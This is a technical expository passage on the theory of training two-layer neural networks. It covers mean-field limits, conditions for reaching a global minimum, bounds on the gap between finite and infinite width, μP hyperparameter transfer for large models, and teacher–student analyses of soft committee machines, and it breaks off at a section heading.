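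Convexity would ensure that training reaches a global minimum if training could move ρ in any direction. In *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018) use an analogy to a gas to explain why it cannot. Neurons move continuously, like gas particles, so mass cannot vanish in one place and reappear in another, as moving along the straight line between two distributions usually requires.

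In the two-dimensional example, suppose every neuron starts on the w₂ axis. Since w₁ starts at zero, it stays zero. The neurons move along the axis until q = 1/3, and the loss stops at 8/3. A network that always outputs zero has a loss of 3, so training has achieved very little, even though neurons at (1, 0) would fit the labels perfectly.

To see what is wrong with this stopping point, define the potential

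Ψ(w) = −A(w) + ∫ U(w, w') dρ(w'),

so that each neuron moves down the slope of Ψ. Training stops when the slope is zero wherever there are neurons. For ρ to be a global minimum, it is enough that all the neurons lie where Ψ is lowest in the whole of weight space. At the stopping point above, Ψ(w) = −(8/3)w₁². The potential is flat along the w₂ axis and lower everywhere else, but no neuron is there to move down it. A neuron even slightly off the axis would move away from it exponentially fast.

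### Conditions for reaching the global minimum

Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, turned this kind of escape into a theorem. One condition is homogeneity: stretching a neuron's parameters by a factor s must multiply its contribution to the output by a fixed power of s. That power is s² for the quadratic activation. The other main condition is that the initial neurons surround the origin, so that any continuous path from a small sphere to a large one meets them. If the flow of ρ then converges at all, it converges to a global minimum. (The theorem also has a technical smoothness condition, which they consider unimportant in practice.)

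Suppose, for contradiction, that the flow converged to a distribution that is not optimal. Then Ψ would be negative in some direction. Training preserves the surrounding property, so some neurons would always point in that direction. Homogeneity would make them grow exponentially, as w₁ does in the example, and this growth would contradict the assumption that the flow converged.

For ReLU networks, the result depends on a frozen outer layer. When both layers train in the usual way, Chizat and Bach cannot define the flow because the gradient has jumps, so they fix the sign of each neuron and replace each inner weight by its signed square. For the sigmoid, a bounded S-shaped activation, their theorem instead requires a trainable outer layer, because the network scales with its output weights but not with its inner ones.

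Mei and colleagues constructed a case in which training can fail with a bounded activation and fixed output weights. The network must separate two Gaussian classes with the same mean but different spreads, and all its output weights equal 1. For an activation that never decreases, they proved that stochastic gradient descent, using each example once, comes close to the lowest possible loss when the dimension d is large. The number of examples needed is proportional to d, and once the number of neurons exceeds a certain multiple of d, adding more does not change this. With an activation that first dips and then rises, the result depended on the scale of the initial weights. In a network with 800 neurons and 320 input dimensions, one scale led to a small loss and another to a large one.

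The limiting equation predicted both outcomes. The classes look the same from every direction, so solving the equation only requires tracking the distribution of the neurons' lengths, which reduces a 320-dimensional problem to one dimension.

Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden (2018), in *Trainability and Accuracy of Neural Networks*, also treated the neurons as interacting particles and derived the same limiting flow.

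### Why there was no rate

Chizat and Bach prove that training cannot settle at a bad distribution, but their proof doesn't show how long training takes to leave one. That depends on how many neurons start in a useful direction, and the theorem assumes only that some do. In 100 dimensions, fewer than one random direction in 10¹⁵ lies within 45 degrees of a given direction, so a real network almost certainly starts with no neurons there, even though an infinite network has some.

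Chizat and Bach describe their theorem as qualitative, but their experiments were more encouraging. For a ReLU teacher with four neurons and two-dimensional inputs, training both layers failed with 5 student neurons but succeeded with 10 and with 100. On several synthetic problems, training succeeded with slightly more neurons than the target needed. Fixing the inner weights on a grid and training only the outer ones instead requires a number of neurons that grows exponentially with the dimension.

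### The gap between finite and infinite networks

The m neurons of a finite network start as independent draws from the initial distribution. The network's output is an average over these neurons, so it differs from the infinite network's output by a squared error of about 1/m. During training the neurons influence one another, so they are no longer exactly independent. The claim that they stay nearly independent is called "propagation of chaos", where "chaos" means independence.

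The standard proof gives each neuron a twin that starts in the same place but moves with the velocity of the infinite network. The twins remain an independent sample, so it only remains to bound the distance between each neuron and its twin. A small separation changes the velocity a little, which increases the separation further. This yields a bound on the squared output gap of order

exp(gt)/m,

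times a polynomial in d, where the constant g depends on how quickly the velocity changes from place to place.

If g = 1 and we ignore the polynomial, keeping the squared gap below 0.01 takes about 2.2 million neurons at t = 10 and 49 billion at t = 20. Mei and colleagues prove a bound of this kind and do not expect to improve it in general, because it also covers unstable dynamics. Near the bad stopping point in the example above, w₁ grows as exp(16t/3), so small differences between two networks there quickly become large.

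Such a bound is useless for long training, which is often necessary. Training may start with a slow escape from an uninformative initialisation, and if the loss falls as a power of t, reaching a small loss also takes a long time.

### A bound that holds for all time

In *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks*, Glasgow and Bruna (2026) replace the exponential bound with one that holds at all times, provided the infinite network's loss falls fast enough. They study the network from the start of this section, with neurons that either move freely or stay on a sphere.

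Let Δ_r be the displacement of neuron r from its twin. To first order,

dΔ_r/dt ≈ D_r Δ_r − (1/m) Σ_s G_rs Δ_s + a sampling error of size about 1/√m.

The matrix D_r describes how the neuron's velocity changes with its own position, and it can amplify the displacement. The matrices G_rs, which describe the effect of the other neurons' displacements, together form a positive semidefinite matrix, so they damp the displacements.

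For neurons that move freely,

D_r = E[(f*(x) − f(x)) σ''(w_r·x) xxᵀ],

where f* is the best possible predictor and f is the infinite network. The remaining error f* − f appears as a factor, so D_r shrinks as the network learns. Its size is at most C√L_t, where L_t is the infinite network's loss above the minimum that label noise makes unavoidable, and C depends on the activation and the data. Over the whole of training, displacements can therefore grow by a factor of at most

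exp(C ∫ √L_t dt).

If L_t falls as t^(−c), then √L_t falls as t^(−c/2), and the integral is finite only if c is greater than 2, which is the t⁻² condition. With C = 1 and L_t = (1 + t)⁻⁴, the integral never exceeds 1, so the factor stays below 2.72. With the same C and L_t = 1/(1 + t), the factor is above 70 million at t = 100.

Limiting the amplification is not enough, because the sampling error keeps pushing the neurons, and their displacements can still grow as t/√m. Glasgow and Bruna use a one-dimensional equation to show why the output can remain accurate anyway. Suppose

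dX/dt = −λX + √λ ε, starting from X = 0,

and suppose a displacement X changes the output by √λ X. Then X approaches ε/√λ, which is large if λ is small, but the change in the output never exceeds ε. With ε = 0.01 and λ = 10⁻⁶, the neuron ends up 10 units away and the output changes by only 0.01. The directions in which neurons can drift furthest are those that hardly affect the output. The theorem therefore bounds the difference between the outputs and makes no such promise about the positions, which is what "weak" refers to in the title.

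These estimates neglect higher-order terms and are reliable only until t is about m^(1/6). By then both networks have a small loss, and gradient flow never increases the loss, so both outputs stay close to the target and therefore to each other.

If the loss falls as t^(−c), the resulting bound on the squared gap at all times is of order m^(−c/6) for c between 2 and 6, and 1/m for larger c, ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on d. Cutting the bound tenfold therefore takes 100 times as many neurons if the loss falls as t⁻³, but only ten times as many if it falls as t⁻⁶. At exactly t⁻², Glasgow and Bruna still obtain a bound, but it shrinks more slowly as m grows, at a rate that depends on C.

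They compare this with a 2020 theorem by Chen, Rotskoff, Bruna and Vanden-Eijnden, which assumes a decay of t⁻⁴. That theorem takes the width to infinity before the training time, so it gives no bound for a network of a given width.

### Neurons, samples and steps

A finite training set and a finite step size also push the neurons away from their counterparts in the infinite network, so the same proof covers them. If the infinite network's loss falls faster than t⁻², a finite network can reach a loss of ε using a number of neurons, training examples and gradient steps polynomial in d/ε. This still holds if the loss stays flat at first for a time of order log d, because a delay of B can multiply the error by exp(CB), where C is a constant, and this factor is polynomial in d when B is of order log d.

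This polynomial can be enormous. For unlimited data and continuous training, the bound on the squared gap is roughly

( exp(20C(B + c/(c − 2))) d/m )^(min(c, 6)/6),

with B and C both at least 1. Even with C = B = 1 and c = 6, the exponential is e⁵⁰, so the bound becomes useful only when m exceeds about 5 × 10²¹ times d. Mei and colleagues found close agreement with the limiting equation using 800 neurons. The theorem tells us how the cost grows with d and 1/ε, but it greatly overestimates how many neurons are needed.

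It also has conditions beyond the decay rate. When the neurons move freely, the activation must be smooth and grow no faster than linearly, which rules out the ReLU and the quadratic activation. The loss above the noise must also fall to zero, so an infinite network of this kind must be able to represent the target.

### Does the loss fall fast enough?

In the quadratic example, we can calculate the decay rate by hand. Late in training, p stays close to 1 − q/3, so the equation for w₂ becomes dq/dt ≈ −(32/3)q². Then q falls as 3/(32t), and the loss, about (8/3)q², falls as t⁻², which only just reaches the boundary even in this simple problem.

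Glasgow and Bruna measured the decay on targets that depend only on the first coordinate of the input. They varied the smoothness of the target by setting a parameter γ to 1, 2, 4 and 8. Each network had 32,768 ReLU neurons, to approximate infinite width, and was trained on 1,024 examples up to t = 512. They tracked the running integral of √L_t, which must level off for the theorem to apply.

With two-dimensional inputs, the integral levelled off for every target except the roughest, γ = 1. This agrees with a 2026 result by Chizat, Colombo and colleagues, who showed that in a variant of this problem the loss eventually falls as t^(−(γ+1)). For γ = 1, the loss falls as t⁻² and the integral grows like log t. With 128-dimensional inputs, the integral levelled off for all four targets, at higher values for rougher targets.

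Simulations on the surface of a sphere tracked the density of neurons directly, and smooth target densities again gave fast enough decay. With a singular target, one without an ordinary density, training still converged to the global minimum but the decay was not fast enough, so fast decay is a stronger requirement than convergence.

These experiments test the theorem's main assumption but not its conclusion, since they do not compare narrow networks with wide ones over time. The ReLU networks also do not meet the theorem's smoothness conditions, and both of their layers were trainable. The assumption looks doubtful for large models because, as Glasgow and Bruna point out, empirical scaling laws show that the loss on many real tasks falls more slowly than t⁻².

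### Training the output weights as well

With a trainable outer layer, a neuron's velocity is proportional to the size of its own weights, so the weights could grow exponentially and make the gap between finite and infinite networks grow too. Glasgow and Bruna argue that the decay condition also prevents this. If X_t is the length of the longest parameter vector, counting the output weight, then

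dX_t/dt ≤ C√L_t X_t, and so X_t ≤ X_0 exp(C ∫ √L_t dt).

The integral is finite by assumption, so the weights stay bounded, and the rest of the proof should go through with worse constants. They offer this as a sketch and have not checked every detail. With a finite training set, they expect to need another assumption, such as a bound on the output weights. The frozen outer layer simplifies the proof but may not be essential to the result.

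### Adding noise

Another way to keep training from getting stuck is to give every neuron a small random push at each step, together with a weak pull towards the origin. The limit of this process is called mean-field Langevin dynamics. In the two-dimensional example, the noise would knock neurons off the w₂ axis, and those neurons would then move towards the solution.

The noisy flow minimises

½ L(ρ) + (s/2) ∫ ‖w‖² dρ(w) − (1/β) × the entropy of ρ,

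where s is the strength of the pull and a larger β means less noise. The entropy is higher for distributions that are more spread out. This objective has a single minimum, at which the density of neurons is proportional to exp(−β(Ψ(w) + s‖w‖²/2)). Mei and colleagues proved that the noisy flow always converges to it under smoothness conditions, without requiring homogeneity or a special initialisation. They have no comparably general result without noise.

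The drawback is the training time. The noise raises the loss by order d/β, so β must grow in proportion to d to keep the loss low. But with so little noise, a neuron may take exponentially long to cross a barrier in the potential. Mei and colleagues expect training times of up to exp(O(d)) in general, although for some problems the time does not grow with d. The width they require is exponential in the training time, so in the worst case it is doubly exponential in d.

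Later work on Langevin dynamics, which Glasgow and Bruna review, removed the growth of the finite-width gap over time. It relies on logarithmic Sobolev inequalities, which ensure that the influence of a noisy system's starting point decays exponentially fast. However, the decay rate can be exponentially small in the dimension, so the exponential factor often reappears in the running time.

### Targets that remain hard

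No analysis of this kind can guarantee efficient learning for every target, because Goel, Gollakota and colleagues proved in 2020 that gradient descent needs more than polynomial resources to learn some networks with a single hidden layer. The theorem of Glasgow and Bruna is consistent with this result because its polynomial guarantee assumes that the infinite network learns quickly. For a hard target that meets the theorem's other conditions, the infinite network's loss must fall too slowly, or stay flat for too long at the start, to satisfy this assumption.

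## A width-scaling rule that reached large models

With an output scaling of 1/m, the neurons of a two-layer network keep moving however many of them there are. Geiger and colleagues extended this scaling to deeper networks in the experiments on clothing images described earlier. Yang and Hu (2020) also extended it in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, where they worked out how the initial weights and the learning rate (the size of each gradient step) should change with width in every layer. Their rule, the maximal update parameterisation (μP), has since been used to choose training settings for language models with billions of weights.

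"Overparameterised" here only means wide. The training examples may far outnumber the neurons.

### Deriving the rule for two layers

Let the output weights absorb the constant c, so that f(x) = Σ a_r σ(w_r·x), and let each a_r have size s. One gradient step on a single example, with error e = y − f(x) and learning rate η, changes the inner weights by

Δw_r = 2ηe a_r σ'(w_r·x) x.

For an input of length about 1, each product w_r·x then changes by about ηs. Each neuron's contribution to the output changes by about ηs², and these changes again add up, to about ηms². We want the first change to be about 1, so that the neurons learn, and the second to be about 1, so that the output neither stands still nor explodes. Solving ηs = 1 and ηms² = 1 gives

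s = 1/m and η = m.

This is the mean-field scaling, and the learning rate of m matches the factor used to speed up time in the previous section. With s = 1/√m, the second condition limits η to about 1, which gives the lazy regime.

If the outer layer also trains, each a_r changes by about its learning rate and the output changes by about m times as much, so the outer layer needs a rate of 1/m. Standard software uses one rate for all layers and output weights of size 1/√m. A wide network then needs a rate of about 1/m to stay stable, and at that rate each inner neuron moves only about m^(−3/2) per step. With 10,000 neurons, that is about one millionth, so the inner layer barely changes.

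### The rule for any depth

A deeper network also has hidden weight matrices, which connect one layer of m neurons to the next. At initialisation, a neuron in the second layer adds up m terms with random signs, and their sum grows like √m, so the initial weights must have size 1/√m. Training adds weight changes that are correlated with the incoming signals. Their contributions to the neuron's input add up to a sum that grows like m, so each change must have size 1/m.

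The table gives the resulting rules from Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), *Tensor Programs V*. SGD is gradient descent on a few examples at a time. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, also rescales each weight's step so that the step size hardly depends on how large the gradient is. The constant η does not depend on the width.

| Weights | Initial variance | SGD learning rate | Adam learning rate |
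|---|---|---|---|
| Input (d inputs to m neurons) | 1/d | ηm | η |
| Hidden (m neurons to m neurons) | 1/m | η | η/m |
| Output (m neurons to the output) | 1/m² | η/m | η/m |

Under Adam, μP sets the learning rate to η/m for the incoming weights of any neuron that adds up m terms. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, also need a change to their attention layers, which compare pairs of vectors by an inner product. μP divides this product by the vectors' dimension instead of the square root of that dimension, because training makes the vectors correlated.

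Yang and Hu also proved that every parameterisation of this kind that stays stable and learns at all either learns features at infinite width or reduces to training with a fixed kernel, but not both. The theorem covers tanh and a smooth version of ReLU, and a number of training steps that does not grow with the width. They note that it fails for a two-layer linear network with a frozen outer layer. In that case σ' is always 1 in the kernel formula given earlier, so the kernel depends only on the output weights. Because those are frozen, the kernel stays constant even when the inner weights move a lot.

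### Why the best learning rate stays the same

Suppose we choose a number k to minimise the average of some function of k(z₁ + … + z_m), where the z's are independent with mean zero and variance 1. The sum has standard deviation √m, so the best k shrinks as the width m grows. If we write k = α/√m, the scaled sum approaches a Gaussian with standard deviation α, and the best α approaches a fixed value. Someone who finds that α = 2 is best with 100 terms can reuse it with 10,000 terms by setting k = 2/√10,000 = 0.02.

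Under μP, the final loss as a function of the learning rate η approaches a fixed curve as the network widens, and its lowest point converges too. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) establishes this for deep linear networks.

Engineers can therefore use μP to search for good hyperparameters, the settings that training does not adjust, on a narrow version of a model and copy them to the large one. This is called hyperparameter transfer. In a test on CIFAR10 using networks with two hidden layers, the best learning rate under the standard parameterisation shifted about tenfold between widths of 256 and 8,192. Under μP, the best rate at width 128 was still the best at 8,192.

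### The transformer experiments of 2022

*Tensor Programs V* then applied the method to language models:

| Large model | Small model used for tuning | Cost of tuning |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, 350 million parameters | 13 million parameters | About one training run of BERT-large |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion parameters | 40 million parameters | 7% of the large model's training |

For BERT-large, the transferred settings gave a test loss of 1.683, compared with 1.731 for a well-tuned baseline. Copying settings from the small model without μP made training diverge.

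The 6.7-billion-parameter model beat the published GPT-3 of the same size on most of the selected benchmarks and was comparable overall to the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3. Its validation loss was 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a rerun with the original settings. But the rerun mistakenly used a different form of attention, and the new model was trained at higher numerical precision after repeated divergences, so better tuning may not explain all of the gain.

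The method does not transfer settings that control overfitting, such as dropout and weight decay, because their best values depend on both model size and the amount of data. Transfer generally worked only above some minimum scale, such as a width of 256 and 5,000 training steps.

These experiments took only a scaling rule from the shallow network. The derivation only estimates how large certain sums are, without using the data or the task, so it still works in a transformer. For the same reason, it does not predict which features the model will learn or how low the loss will fall, and the value of η has to be found by a search. The mean-field equation does predict where the neurons of a two-layer network go. Yang and Hu derived counterparts for deeper networks and computed one exactly for Word2Vec, an early method of representing words as vectors, but the tuning method does not use these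 calculations.

### Depth and mixtures of experts

*Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) confirms that the best learning rate transfers across width at larger sizes. The best rate for a model with 0.24 billion parameters carried over to wider versions with 0.7, 2.27 and 8.02 billion parameters and the same number of layers. Under the standard parameterisation, the best rate changed with width.

Scaling depth requires a separate rule. In a residual network, such as a transformer, each layer adds a correction to a running vector. The sum of L random corrections grows like √L, so the usual extension of μP multiplies each correction by 1/√L. Yao, Wu and Gao (2025), in *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks*, proved that with this scaling, training approaches a well-defined limit as width and depth grow.

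Gradient descent uses each weight matrix twice, once to compute the output and once, transposed, to compute the gradient. The main difficulty was that this reuse creates correlations during training that persist even at infinite width. They found that each layer's correlations contribute only about 1/L², so the total over L layers is about 1/L, which approaches zero as the network gets deeper.

Their proof covers residual blocks with a single layer, whereas transformer blocks contain several. In *Super Consistency of Neural Network Landscapes and Learning Rate Transfer*, Noci, Meterez and colleagues (2024) found that the learning rate transferred across depth with one layer per block but not with several. A factor of 1/L also gives a stable limit, in which the running vector changes smoothly from layer to layer instead of fluctuating randomly. Simon and colleagues report that transformers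 scaled in these two ways reach qualitatively different solutions, and that it is not yet clear which limit matters more.

Many large models now use mixture-of-experts layers, in which a small router sends each piece of text to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. Such a layer can grow by adding experts or by enlarging them. Jiang, Bordelon and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Experts Layers*, derived a parameterisation that covers both, along with width and depth. Settings transferred reliably between models with 51 million and 2 billion parameters when all of them trained on the same amount of text. Settings found in short runs of small models also gave good results in longer runs of larger ones. The right scaling for these layers is still under discussion. *How to Scale Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) proposes replacing μP with a "maximally scale-stable"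 parameterisation.

### Do real networks behave like infinite ones?

In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) trained networks of many widths under μP and looked for the width beyond which the loss curves nearly coincide.

| Task | Width at which loss curves roughly agree |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m (5 million small images), one pass | 128 |
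| ImageNet (photographs), four passes | 512 |
| Wikitext-103 (encyclopedia text), one pass | about 4,000 |

These widths are realistic, since the largest GPT-3 model has a width of 12,288. Sufficiently wide networks had similar losses and also gave similar predictions on individual test examples, and wide transformers developed nearly identical attention patterns.

On ImageNet and text, however, narrower networks fell behind as training went on, and the width needed for agreement grew with training time. Part of this gap is random variation from the initial weights, which averaging several networks removes. Geiger and colleagues had found that such averaging improved networks of intermediate width about as much as widening them did. But on the harder tasks that Vyas and colleagues studied, an average of many narrow networks still did worse than a single wide one, and most of the gap was a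 systematic effect of narrowness.

Repeated passes over the same data weakened the agreement further. The training loss then kept changing with width even in the widest networks, although the test loss still converged.

### The best learning rate settles before the loss does

The theory behind μP describes the limit of infinite width with a fixed number of training steps. Simon and colleagues point out that practical widths are far smaller than the number of training examples, so this theory does not fully explain why transfer works. For example, a language model may have a width of around ten thousand and train on trillions of words or word fragments.

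*Tensor Programs V* describes a related puzzle, which is why the best learning rate stops changing at a much smaller width than the loss does. Transfer is useful only if the small model is wide enough for its best learning rate to have settled, while its loss would still improve with more width. Otherwise there would be no reason to train the large model.

Noci and colleagues looked for an answer in the sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss. On a quadratic loss, gradient descent diverges when the learning rate exceeds 2 divided by the sharpness, so sharpness limits the usable learning rate. Under μP, the sharpness followed almost the same curve at every width. The difference in loss from a very wide network, however, grew as training time to the power 0.6 or more, so doubling the training time increased it by at least half. Under the lazy scaling, sharpness fell as width increased,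 and the learning rate did not transfer. These results show a correlation between width-independent sharpness and learning-rate transfer, but the link between sharpness and the best learning rate remains unclear.

Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025) made the question precise in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*. Near its minimum, the loss is roughly quadratic in the learning rate, so a learning rate that is off by b raises the loss roughly in proportion to b². They call transfer "fast" if this increase shrinks more quickly with width than the loss gap between finite-width and infinite-width networks. They proved that, for the same total computation, transfer beats tuning the large model directly exactly when it is fast.

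Suppose, for example, that b and the loss gap both shrink as 1/m, there is one setting to tune, and the computation for a training run grows as m². Their formulas then imply that 100 times more computation cuts the shortfall in performance about 6-fold with direct tuning and 10-fold with transfer.

μP does not guarantee fast transfer, and their counterexample is a two-layer ReLU network. Its target depended on a few hidden directions of a Gaussian input. The best learning rate shifted abruptly at a width of 8,192, and the value that had suited narrower networks became clearly worse.

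To explain why language models behave better, Ghosh and colleagues split each update into the few directions that reduce the loss most and the rest. In transformers of different widths, the leading directions accounted for most of the improvement and contributed nearly the same amount at every width, while the remaining directions contributed more in wider networks. They conjecture that the leading directions determine the best learning rate and the rest produce the benefit of width. The split was less clear with Muon, a newer optimiser that spreads its progress over many directions, so fast transfer may depend on the optimiser.

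Sakai and Imaizumi (2026), in *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons*, let the number of training steps T grow with the width. They study a linear network with frozen input and output layers and one trainable matrix between them. At infinite width, each step multiplies the error along an eigenvector of the data matrix by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the suitably scaled eigenvalue. If the eigenvalues are 2/3 and 1/3, the best learning rate for long training is η = 2, and the factors are −1/3 and 1/3. A smaller rate makes the second error shrink more slowly, and a larger one makes the first overshoot more.

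The best rate thus depends only on the largest and smallest eigenvalues, and at finite width it differs from its infinite-width value by about 1/√m. The extra loss from using a transferred rate, as a share of the loss gap, is about T/√m, where T is the number of training steps. Transfer is therefore fast if T grows more slowly than √m. At a width of 10,000, √m is 100, whereas the small BERT model in *Tensor Programs V* trained for 100,000 steps. The condition is sufficient but has not been shown to be necessary, so it neither rules out fast transfer in longer runs nor explains it.

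Sakai and Imaizumi also found a case in which the best learning rate converges but transfer isn't fast. If all the eigenvalues are equal, the infinite network can remove its entire error in one step at the right rate. The loss gap of a finite network and the extra loss from using its best learning rate in the infinite network then both shrink as m^(−T).

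## A student network larger than its teacher

The tests of μP compared networks of different widths on tasks for which nobody knows how many neurons are enough. If a teacher network with M neurons produces the labels, M neurons are enough, and researchers can measure how extra neurons affect the test error. A student with K > M neurons is overparameterised relative to its teacher and has L = K − M surplus neurons. With noisy labels, surplus neurons raise the final error if every output weight is fixed at 1, but they can lower it if the output weights are trainable or fixed at a smaller value.

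### The soft committee machine

A soft committee machine is a two-layer network whose output weights all equal 1, so its output is the sum of its neurons' responses. The usual activation is g(z) = erf(z/√2). (The letter g replaces σ because σ² now stands for the variance of the label noise.) The teacher has the same form, with fixed weight vectors w*_1, …, w*_M, and the labels are

y = Σ g(w*_n·x) + σζ,

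where ζ is standard Gaussian noise. The d coordinates of each input are also independent standard Gaussians, and the weight vectors have length about 1.

Saad and Solla, in *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks* (1995), described such a student by its overlaps, the inner products between weight vectors:

Q_ik = w_i·w_k, R_in = w_i·w*_n, T_nm = w*_n·w*_m.

R_in measures how closely student neuron i matches teacher neuron n, Q_ik compares student neurons i and k, and T_nm compares teacher neurons n and m and never changes. With d = 784 inputs, K = 8 student neurons and M = 4 teacher neurons, the student has 6,272 weights, but Q and R together contain only 68 distinct numbers.

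These numbers determine the test error. An input affects the two outputs only through the projections w_i·x and w*_n·x, which are jointly Gaussian with covariances Q, R and T. For erf, the average over inputs has a closed form:

ε = (1/π) [ Σ arcsin(Q_ik/√((1+Q_ii)(1+Q_kk))) + Σ arcsin(T_nm/√((1+T_nn)(1+T_mm))) − 2 Σ arcsin(R_in/√((1+Q_ii)(1+T_nn))) ].

Here ε is half the mean squared difference between the student's output and the teacher's noiseless output. If both networks have a single neuron with a weight vector of length 1, ε simplifies to (2/π)(π/6 − arcsin(R/2)), which falls from 1/3 at R = 0 to zero at R = 1.

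### From single examples to differential equations

Online gradient descent uses each example only once. An example changes w_i by (η/d) δ_i x, where δ_i is the slope g'(w_i·x) multiplied by the error (the label minus the student's output). Taking the inner product with w*_n shows that R_in changes by (η/d) δ_i (w*_n·x). The change in Q_ik has two terms of this kind and a third, (η/d)² δ_i δ_k (x·x). Since x·x is close to d, the third term is also of order 1/d and remains comparable to the other two in high dimensions.

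One example therefore moves the overlaps by only about 1/d. A noticeable change takes about d examples, and over that many examples the random fluctuations average out. If t is the number of examples divided by d, the overlaps obey

dR_in/dt = η⟨δ_i (w*_n·x)⟩,

dQ_ik/dt = η⟨δ_i (w_k·x) + δ_k (w_i·x)⟩ + η²⟨δ_i δ_k⟩,

where the angle brackets denote averages over inputs and noise. These averages also depend only on the overlaps, so the equations are complete.

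Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*, proved that the equations become exact as d grows. Over any fixed range of t, the expected deviation of the actual overlaps from the equations' solution is at most a constant divided by √d. The proof requires a bounded activation with bounded first and second derivatives, so it covers erf but not ReLU or linear activations. In a simulation with d = 784, a single training run followed the predicted error closely.

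This limit keeps the number of neurons fixed and takes the input dimension to infinity. The mean-field theorems on reaching a global minimum do not apply, because they require the number of neurons to go to infinity.

### The plateau and specialisation

Saad and Solla solved the equations for a student and a teacher with three neurons each, noiseless labels and perpendicular teacher vectors of length 1. The error first dropped quickly and then stayed almost constant for a long time. On this plateau every student neuron has the same overlap with every teacher neuron. For K = M and a small learning rate, the overlaps are

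Q_ik = 1/(2K − 1), R_in = 1/√(K(2K − 1)).

With three neurons, R_in is about 0.26, so each student vector is about 0.26 times the sum of the teacher vectors. The error is 0.0203, compared with 0.5 for a network that always outputs zero. The student has already learned most of the function, although none of its neurons matches a particular teacher neuron.

The plateau is unstable. If a student neuron's overlap with one teacher neuron is slightly larger than its other overlaps, the difference grows exponentially. At first the larger overlap grows by exactly as much as the others shrink in total, so the error hardly changes. For three neurons and η = 0.1, the difference grows by a factor of e about every 217d examples, and for large K this time is proportional to K. Eventually each student neuron aligns with a different teacher neuron, which is called specialisation, and the error falls sharply.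 The error then decays exponentially to zero, provided η is below a threshold, which is about 1.6 for three neurons.

### Why surplus neurons fit noise

A student with L more neurons than its M-neuron teacher can also reach zero error if the labels are noiseless. M of its neurons align with the teacher's, and the weight vectors of the other L shrink to zero. Label noise keeps the student from settling exactly on this solution.

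To calculate the remaining error, Goldt and colleagues used the fact that neurons with the same role are interchangeable. This reduced K(K + M) equations to eight, which they expanded around the noiseless solution. For a small learning rate, the final error is

ε ≈ (σ²η/2π)(L + M/√3).

With M = 4, the second factor is 2.31 for a student of the teacher's size and 6.31 for a student with eight neurons, so doubling the number of neurons multiplies the error by about 2.7. The full expression, without the small-η approximation, agreed closely with simulations.

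We can check the cost of one surplus neuron by hand. Its target is zero, and near zero erf(z/√2) is almost linear with slope √(2/π). The squared length Q of its weight vector then obeys

dQ/dt = (2/π)(−2ηQ + η²σ²).

The first term describes how gradient descent shrinks the vector. The second comes from the label noise, which pushes the vector in a random direction at each example. The two balance at Q = ησ²/2, where the neuron adds Q/π = σ²η/2π to the error, which matches the formula. Each noisy label pushes all the surplus neurons in nearly the same direction, so together they behave like one neuron with a learning rate L times as large. Their total error is therefore proportional to L.

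A neuron aligned with a teacher neuron adds less error by a factor of √3 because its projections are larger and often fall on the flatter parts of erf, where label noise changes the weights less.

The student sees each example only once here, so it does not memorise noisy labels. However, the noise in recent examples always affects its weights, and longer training does not remove this effect. A smaller learning rate reduces the resulting error proportionally but requires more examples. Even with η = 1/K, the error rises with L before it levels off. Gradually lowering the learning rate towards zero, as is usual for large language models, would remove this source of error.

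Goldt and colleagues tested how far the result depends on their assumptions. Weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero, never helped a student with surplus neurons. Averaging the gradient over several examples lowered the error, but a student the same size as the teacher still did best. Replacing the Gaussian inputs with MNIST images, still labelled by a teacher network, gave almost the same curve.

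With a four-neuron teacher and a fixed set of about 39,000 examples, non-linear students did best when they also had four neurons, but larger students did best when there were only about 3,100 examples. The formula therefore describes training with plentiful data, and we can learn little from it about the case where overparameterisation is most puzzling, when parameters outnumber examples.

### Smaller output weights reverse the result

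The calculation for one neuron extends to arbitrary output weights a_i. For a small learning rate and a student that can reproduce its teacher exactly, the final error is

ε ≈ (ησ²/4) Σ a_i² ⟨g'(w_i·x)²⟩.

Noise spreads each neuron's weight vector by an amount that does not depend on its output weight a_i, because a larger a_i strengthens the random pushes and the correction equally. This spread contributes to the squared error in proportion to a_i². If all the output weights are 1, every new neuron adds a positive term to the error. But if K neurons copy the same teacher neuron and each has output weight 1/K, the squares of their output weights add up to 1/K, so the error falls as K grows.

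Goldt and colleagues found that erf students reach this kind of solution when both layers train. In one run with a two-neuron teacher and a five-neuron student, two student neurons aligned with the first teacher neuron and three with the second. The output weights in each group added up to roughly that teacher neuron's output weight. Goldt and colleagues call this the denoising solution, in which the student averages several noisy estimates of each teacher neuron.

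For a one-neuron teacher with output weight v*, they obtained

ε ≈ η(σv*)²/(2√3 πK).

With v* = 1 and K = 4, this error is about 25 times smaller than that of a student whose output weights are all fixed at 1. Large students did not always reach the denoising solution. Some stayed for a long time on a plateau where their neurons were unevenly divided among the teacher neurons.

The improvement does not require a trainable outer layer. In *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning*, Richert, Worschech and Rosenow (2021) froze the student's output weights at √M/K and the teacher's at 1/√M. All the student neurons then learned, and with noisy labels the final error fell roughly as 1/K. So the rising error of the original soft committee machine is due to the size of its frozen output weights.

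The smaller weights slow learning down. At a fixed learning rate, the plateau's length grows in proportion to K, and with noiseless labels the error eventually falls as t⁻² instead of exponentially. The decay is slower because two student neurons may copy the same teacher neuron. If one's weight vector shifts slightly and the other's shifts equally far in the opposite direction, the output does not change to first order, so gradient descent corrects the shifts very slowly. Richert and colleagues show that such shifts shrink as 1/√t. They affect the output only through their squares, which fall as 1/t, so the squared error falls as t⁻². The mean-field example with a quadratic activation had the same rate.

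### Linear and ReLU students

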